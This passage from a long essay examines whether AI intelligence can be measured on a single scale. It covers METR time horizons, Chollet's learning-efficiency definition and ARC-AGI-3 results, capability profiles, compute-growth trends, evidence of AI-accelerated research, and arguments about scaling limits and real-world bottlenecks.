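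The best reply is to tie the scale to a real quantity. METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, and hours meet Michell's test. If a model's horizon doubles, it can complete tasks that take people twice as long, and that claim doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index isn't tied to a quantity in this way, so the size of the differences between its scores depends on modelling assumptions.

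An anchored scale still measures only performance on the tasks it is anchored to. Ord notes that METR's tasks are routine professional work on a computer, and that the longest take people 16 hours. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks of this kind, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Anchoring the scale also doesn't settle whether progress is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with S-shaped curves, which match the existing measurements better than METR's exponential does. But the S-curves have more adjustable constants, and they level off by assumption unless there is another breakthrough.

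A ranking can also become a proper scale, as happened with temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agree on which of two baths is hotter, but if we mark the same two temperatures on both and divide the space between the marks evenly, their readings differ slightly between those points. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Carnot's theory of the ideal engine to define a temperature scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid. A theory of intelligence might one day define a similar scale, though Kelly is right that nobody yet knows what the unit would be. The measurement argument therefore succeeds against Altman's talk of "linearly increasing intelligence", but it doesn't show that no scale is possible.

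### Skill and the ability to learn

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks most benchmarks are wrong to measure only skill. A system's skill can come from knowledge its builders put in, from practice, or from an ability to learn. With enough built-in knowledge and practice, a system can become highly skilled at almost any fixed task, even if it learns very slowly. So if intelligence is the ability to learn, a test of skill alone can't measure it.

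In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

intelligence = the average over tasks of [ generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it has received since. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.8, and both started with priors of 0.1. If one needed 0.3 units of experience and the other needed 1.5, they score 2 and 0.5 respectively.

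Chollet defines these quantities through program length, so they depend on the reference machine and nobody can calculate them exactly. He objects to scoring intelligence by skill, but not to a single scale as such, since his own formula yields a single number. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, describes learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether everything we call intelligence reduces to it.

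Chollet designed a practical test, ARC-AGI, to keep priors and experience equal by using unfamiliar puzzles that need only very basic knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People find this easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives 24 percent as the best result on the second version's private puzzles in the 2025 competition. Accuracy can also hide large differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar scores whose costs differed more than a thousandfold.

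The third version consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen. The testers set the standard by having about 500 members of the public play and taking the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

At first the results fitted Chollet's argument well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, but did badly at the games. It did badly partly because of the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the two settings let the model keep its reasoning from earlier moves and condense long histories.

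In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the organisation that runs the test, gave it 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another on the same day. In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's settings had done for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

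| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

ARC Prize uses the Standard set-up to compare models from different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in that set-up, so the fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared 7.8 with 99.9 instead. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

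With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency in moves to keep distinguishing people from AI. Chollet's distinction between skill and learning still holds, but this result removes its best current example. Defenders of ordinary benchmarks can now reply that skill and learning ability tend to improve together, so skill can be used as a sign of learning ability.

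That reply isn't conclusive. The test counts moves in the new game but leaves out the enormous amount of training before it, which Chollet's formula would include wherever it was relevant. The ranking can also change depending on which resource is measured. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for about 1,470 attempts at a game at the test's basic rate. *ARC-AGI-3* calls reducing data, time, computing and risk to a count of moves an "opinionated decision".

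ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a broader worry that the whole series may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

### Is anyone a generalist?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that people have general intelligence. They argue that evolution made people good at what their survival depended on and bad at much else. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, loses to programs that aren't particularly hard to write. They also argue that because resources are limited, a system that concentrates on one task will usually beat one that divides its effort among many. They conclude that builders should give up generality as a goal and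 aim for systems that quickly learn whatever is useful. They would measure progress by the speed of learning, which they acknowledge is close to Chollet's measure.

Yann LeCun, one of the four authors, is a pioneer of deep learning and Meta's former chief AI scientist. He had made the same case on a podcast in December 2025. In remarks quoted by Fast Company (2025), he said people seem general to themselves because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to grasp. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success in every computable environment. He argued that brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and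 data.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides have a point, but neither notion of generality would be much use as a measure. Hassabis's standard hardly separates one system from another, since an ordinary laptop with enough extra memory can also compute anything computable, and no system is general by LeCun's standard. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that the two men did agree that the language models of the time were no path to human-level intelligence.

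A stronger defence treats generality as a matter of degree. Genewein and colleagues say that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks but will eventually lose to it as the set grows broader, if both learn from the same data. Nobody can build AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues also suggest limiting the comparison to tasks that people care about now or will later. On that basis, a system that does many such tasks well is more general than AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, even if AlphaFold is better at its one task.

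Goldfeder and colleagues would face the same choice of tasks. A system may learn languages faster than another but learn games more slowly, so measuring overall learning speed requires deciding how much weight to give each task. They restrict their goal to tasks with "utility" but leave open how to define it. The no free lunch theorems also give their argument less support than it needs, because real problems share structure that a system can learn and use for many tasks.

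Specialization and generality can coexist, too. Some large models send each query to a small part of the network that suits it. This is evidence that specialization works, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, but the user still has one system that can do many things. Carlsen loses to chess programs, but people wrote those programs. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument is persuasive as advice for building a protein predictor, but it doesn't show that breadth has no value or that we can't compare systems by their breadth.

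### Uneven profiles

Even if we agree on which abilities matter, adding up their scores treats the abilities as interchangeable. A tenth more knowledge then makes up for a tenth less memory, whatever the task. But many tasks need several abilities at once, and strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another, so a system's total score may be a poor guide to what it can do.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supply both a total and the profile behind it. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They adapted the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and assessed two of OpenAI's models:

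| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, which includes recalling the next day how a user's draft novel ended. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no ability to store memories, yet be badly impaired by this amnesia. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether such a system could be called generally intelligent.

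Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine, which is held back by its weakest part. But their total adds up the scores for each ability, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. If we scored each model by its weakest ability instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0, which would hide the improvement from 27 to 57. Adding the scores exaggerates what GPT-5 can do on tasks that need a lasting memory, but using only the lowest score ignores real improvements on other tasks.

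Builders can partly make up for a weak ability with a strong one. For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Astra scored much higher when it kept its reasoning between moves, which also suggests that weak memory can limit performance in other areas.

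One defence of a single number is that the choice of weights sometimes doesn't affect the ranking. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. When each of two systems is better at something, the ranking depends on the weights, and it makes sense to set them for a particular use. For example, a translation agency and a robot maker should weight vision differently. Hendrycks and colleagues keep equal weights to reward breadth, but recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

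A profile this uneven is compatible with the strong general factor in benchmark scores, because a general factor summarises how models differ from each other and can miss something they all lack. Factor analysis relies on correlations between scores, which depend on differences between models. If every model scores 0 for storing memories, that score can't correlate with the others, so the analysis can't reveal the gap.

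The scores for GPT-5 are a year old, and later models may have filled some of the gaps. But *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) still describes AI as "jagged", meaning it can excel at tasks people find very hard and do badly on ones that look easy. The paper puts this down to training data, which record what people do but reveal little about some of the mental processes behind it. Ord suggests another cause. Much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and models may improve less where there is no clear way to score an answer.

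If *Cognitive Dark Matter* is right, training on data about mental processes should make AI systems' abilities more even. Until then, a total score can rise steadily while the gaps remain. Genewein and colleagues, who use the Legg–Hutter score as their ideal measure, say that it would rise smoothly with computing power if the algorithms were ideal, but they accept that the abilities of real systems may still be jagged compared with people's. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes to assess systems across a range of cognitive abilities, and builds on an earlier framework that treats intelligence as having many dimensions.

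## What a law would imply for scaling and general intelligence

A law of intelligence would matter most to people who want to know what larger AI systems will be able to do. Getting from such a law to a forecast takes four premises:

1. There is a best possible learner.
2. Training on broad data moves neural networks towards it.
3. More compute keeps moving them in that direction.
4. A system close to the best learner does well at nearly every task, including tasks that require action.

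If all four are true, enough compute will produce a machine that is good at nearly everything. But any one of them could be false even if the others are true or close to true.

If there is no best learner overall, only several that are each best for a particular prior or limit on resources, networks could still improve with scale, and forecasters could still extend the measured trends. But systems from different companies might end up with different strengths, and they would have no common theoretical limit.

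If a best learner exists but training on broad data doesn't lead towards it, networks must be approaching something else. For a model trained on text, that might be perfect imitation of what people write, including their mistakes. More compute would then improve the imitation, but general intelligence would need a different kind of training.

Networks could also head in the right direction and then get stuck. Genewein and colleagues point out that builders make learning feasible by limiting what a system can consider, such as how much text it can read at once. More compute doesn't remove such a limit, so progress would stall until somebody redesigned the system. Its owners could still run more copies of it.

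Finally, a system could come very close to the optimum and still be bad at important tasks. Failing completely in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits lowers an agent's Legg–Hutter score by less than a thousandth of a point. A skilled profession might have a complexity of thousands of bits, and failing at it would barely affect the score. Good predictions also don't guarantee good actions, because an agent still has to plan, and it can't undo some of its mistakes.

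### Google DeepMind's continuum

Genewein and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They place all systems on one continuum, ordered by Legg–Hutter score. AGI is at about median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further along. As a rough standard, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do so in a tenth of the time or less. AIXI, or "universal AI", is at the far end.

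The continuum has the same weakness as the score, because both depend on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues accept that this may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. This is sensible engineering, but somebody has to decide which sources are interesting, and the optimum depends on that choice.

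Research on agents such as Self-AIXI suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. Research on neural networks suggests that training with log loss can, in principle, produce a universal predictor. Genewein and colleagues therefore see some support for the conjecture that developers can get quite far with today's approach of training a huge model to predict data from the whole internet (pre-training) and then adding planning and search.

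Genewein and colleagues rightly call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The internet is not a sample of all computable environments, and log loss gives no extra weight to short programs. Nobody knows how closely the planning that developers add to language models resembles AIXI's. Genewein and colleagues also say that current models have trouble with very long tasks, reliable planning and continual learning (learning from experience after training has ended).

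In theory, compute alone would be enough for general intelligence, because some approximations to AIXI are guaranteed to improve as they get more of it. But simple versions need much more compute for each equal improvement than for the one before. If each improvement took a thousand times as much compute as the last, ten improvements would multiply the compute needed by 10³⁰. Chess programs became strong by learning which moves to ignore, since no computer could examine every line of play.

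### Ten times the effective compute each year

Genewein and colleagues use three trends to estimate how fast effective compute is growing. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make each calculation count for about 3 times as much. Multiplying these gives yearly growth of 11.25 times, which the researchers round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

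Under Altman's log rule, every tenfold increase adds the same amount of intelligence. If we call that amount one point, the yearly gain depends on which trends continue:

| Trends that continue | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly gain under the log rule |
|---|---|---|
| All three | about 10 times | 1 point |
| All three, with algorithms improving 6 times a year | 22.5 times | 1.35 points |
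| Hardware and algorithms, with spending flat | 4.5 times | 0.65 points |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 0.18 points |

The figure of 6 for algorithms is a higher estimate that Genewein and colleagues also cite. If all three trends continue, each year adds one point. But if ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow tenfold every year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between.

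AI systems that help with AI research could also change the pace. Suppose the first point of intelligence takes a year to add, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. The total time would never exceed two years, however many points we add, so intelligence would become infinite by then. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and delays to make any such growth level off long before that, but they don't know when.

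There is now some evidence of a speed-up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

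This is important evidence because METR saw results for unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi notes in the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. But the evidence has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the data METR found most useful, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

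The speed-up is hard to explain under the log rule, because doubling the yearly gain would require effective compute to grow about 100-fold a year instead of 10-fold. If hardware and spending grew as before, algorithms would have to improve roughly 30-fold a year instead of 3-fold. That may have happened, but researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to reach a given performance. If they infer the 30-fold figure from the index itself, no change in the index could refute the log rule.

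### Why the optimum gives no date

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how far away it is and how fast systems are approaching it. A law of the optimum gives neither. Genewein and colleagues deliberately leave the thresholds on their continuum vague, and nobody can calculate a real system's position on it. Engineers likewise couldn't use Carnot's limit to predict when someone would build a steam engine that reached half of it.

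Forecasters therefore get their dates from measured trends. In *AI #194*, Zvi reports several of their reactions to METR's report. Daniel Kokotajlo made a runaway acceleration of AI progress in 2027 his baseline scenario, and Paul Christiano warned of a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Zvi takes the danger seriously but thinks people changed their estimates too much. Neither the forecasts nor Zvi's criticism depended on a new argument about the best possible learner.

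Trends can also mislead. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Anthropic's index has since risen faster, though this doesn't directly test the forecast because the index and the time horizon are different measures.

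### Four cases for a forecaster

What a forecaster should expect also depends on whether one number can describe intelligence. Combining the optimum and single-quantity claims gives four cases:

| Claims that hold | Progress across tasks | Ceiling | Extending an index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Abilities rise together | The same for every system | Works until systems get near the ceiling |
| Only the optimum claim | Uneven, perhaps until close to the ceiling | One ceiling for the weighted total | Predicts the total but not particular abilities |
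| Only the single-quantity claim | Abilities rise together | No ceiling from the theory | Works for as long as the trend lasts |
| Neither | Each ability takes its own course | May differ between abilities | Depends on which benchmarks are in the index |

Even if both claims hold, progress over time need not be smooth, because somebody could suddenly find a much better algorithm. Smooth progress requires the regularity claim as well.

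If only the optimum claim holds, profiles should become more even near the top. With ten abilities worth 10 points each, a system with 57 points can still score 0 on one of them, as GPT-5 did, but a system with 95 points must score at least 5 on each. This holds only if the abilities have similar weights. The Legg–Hutter weights would still allow large gaps on complicated tasks.

If neither claim holds, a trend in one ability is of little use for predicting another. The 2025 Second Thoughts essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example. Someone who looked at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but couldn't have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

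OpenAI has proposed its own candidate for the single number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should compare models by their log-perplexity after pre-training, which is their average log loss per token when predicting text. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, models developed powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't have predicted them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

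Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The measure leaves out most of OpenAI's progress in those years, which came from post-training and from models that reason at length. This is strong evidence against treating pre-training loss as the single quantity. Companies are also hard to compare because they use different data and tokenize text differently. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artifact of the measurement.

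We also can't tell from the loss how much room for improvement remains, because we don't know the lowest loss possible. Mint's *Explained* lists this unknown floor among the problems Pachocki concedes. If the floor is 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.80 removed 18 percent of the loss that better prediction could remove; if it is 0.6, the same fall removed 35 percent. The floor limits how well text can be predicted, but it doesn't necessarily limit intelligence.

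An index of benchmark scores covers training of every kind, but it has gaps too. In *AI #195*, Zvi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the Epoch index, while early comments from users were unpromising. In *AI #197*, he judges Astra more intelligent than before but worse in many practical ways. This is one user's opinion, but it is what we would expect if a total score can rise while some abilities decline. In *AI #196*, he reports a rapid run of mathematical proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, and also calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

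Extrapolating from an index is riskiest where nobody can check the result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used the link between Anthropic's index and METR's time horizons to estimate how Claude Mythos would do. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* put Mythos's time horizon at more than two working weeks. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so its tests couldn't confirm or refute a figure that large.

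In all four cases, the ceiling could be near human level or far above it. Genewein and colleagues think progress is unlikely to stop near human level, because computers can be made faster and programs can be copied along with everything they have learned. Even if each copy were only as capable as a person, millions working together might achieve much more. How well such groups would work is unknown and probably depends on whether the task can be divided into parts.

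Physics and mathematics set some firm limits. No signal travels faster than light, and no program can solve the halting problem. But we can rarely use these limits to determine whether a particular feat is possible. For example, no computer could search through all of chess to play provably perfect moves, yet ordinary programs beat every human player.

### Doubts about scaling alone

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, accepts that scaling worked but thinks further progress needs new ideas. In a November 2025 interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, he called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said that an age of research was beginning again. He argued that pre-training data are finite and that models generalise much worse than people. A model may fix one programming bug by adding another, then bring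 back the first when asked to correct the second. He still expects AI to one day do everything people can do, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist*.

Yann LeCun also doubts the method, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative. His systems predict a compressed summary of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel. An agent could use these predictions to evaluate actions before taking them. A robot trained in roughly this way learned to move objects it had never seen.

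Both men want systems that learn from less experience. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice. The comparison is partly unfair because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move, and evolution supplied useful biases before that. But the gap is real, since the figure also leaves out Waymo's billions of simulated miles.

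Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry that today's models can only recombine concepts people have already invented. They think a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The recent proofs don't settle whether models have this limit, since a proof can be new without introducing a new concept. The thought experiment doesn't settle it either, because getting from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity took generations of people, who could also run experiments.

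*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes much further than Sutskever or LeCun. It claims that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. This would be a serious obstacle if general intelligence requires a faithful model of the brain. But chess programs surpassed people without modelling how people think, so the essay needs a separate argument that general ability is different.

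By late 2026 the evidence favoured the sceptics less, though it didn't refute them. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 had used less compute for pre-training than its predecessor. The article attributed this to a shortage of chips and cheaper ways to improve models, and predicted only a pause in scaling. OpenAI's figures fit that prediction, since Zvi notes that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI credits the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. Sutskever was therefore right that more research was needed, but so far it has improved the existing method instead of replacing it.

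Data have not run out yet either. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up high-quality human text later this decade. Models can generate more data, but training them naively on their own output makes them worse. To improve a model, the output has to be better than what it would normally produce, as when a chess program searches ahead and then learns from the moves it found. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. METR said it had no confidence in this conclusion, which had changed several times during its investigation.

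Continual learning is harder to assess. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported claims that Sutskever's company had a model whose parameters change as it reads. Sutskever had said nothing, and the claims came from an investor, an anonymous tweet and unnamed experts, so they are weak evidence that anyone has solved continual learning.

### When thinking isn't the slow part

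Even a correct law of intelligence might be little help in predicting how fast the world would change. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes this argument in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. The physicists were essential despite their small share of the cost, but better physicists could not have replaced the plants.

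Medicine has a similar problem, because experiments on living things can take years. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for thinking and eight for trials. If AI cuts the thinking time to zero, the drug still takes eight years, which is only 1.25 times as fast. AI could save more time by choosing drugs that are more likely to succeed, so that fewer trials are needed. Mukunda grants that intelligence can improve the success rate, and notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also discussed in 2024 what would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful.

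Research also tends to get harder. Mukunda cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if AI systems become as good as human researchers, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would multiply their number by 18 in about 15 months. This reply holds for the thinking involved in research, but they accept that artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments and factories.

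Evidence from late 2026 fits Mukunda's argument fairly well. The most striking advances have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly. AI research shares some of this advantage because many of its experiments run on computers, so faster progress in AI research doesn't imply faster progress in medicine. AI research still depends on chips, power and long training runs. Zvi notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of such bottlenecks from the public report.
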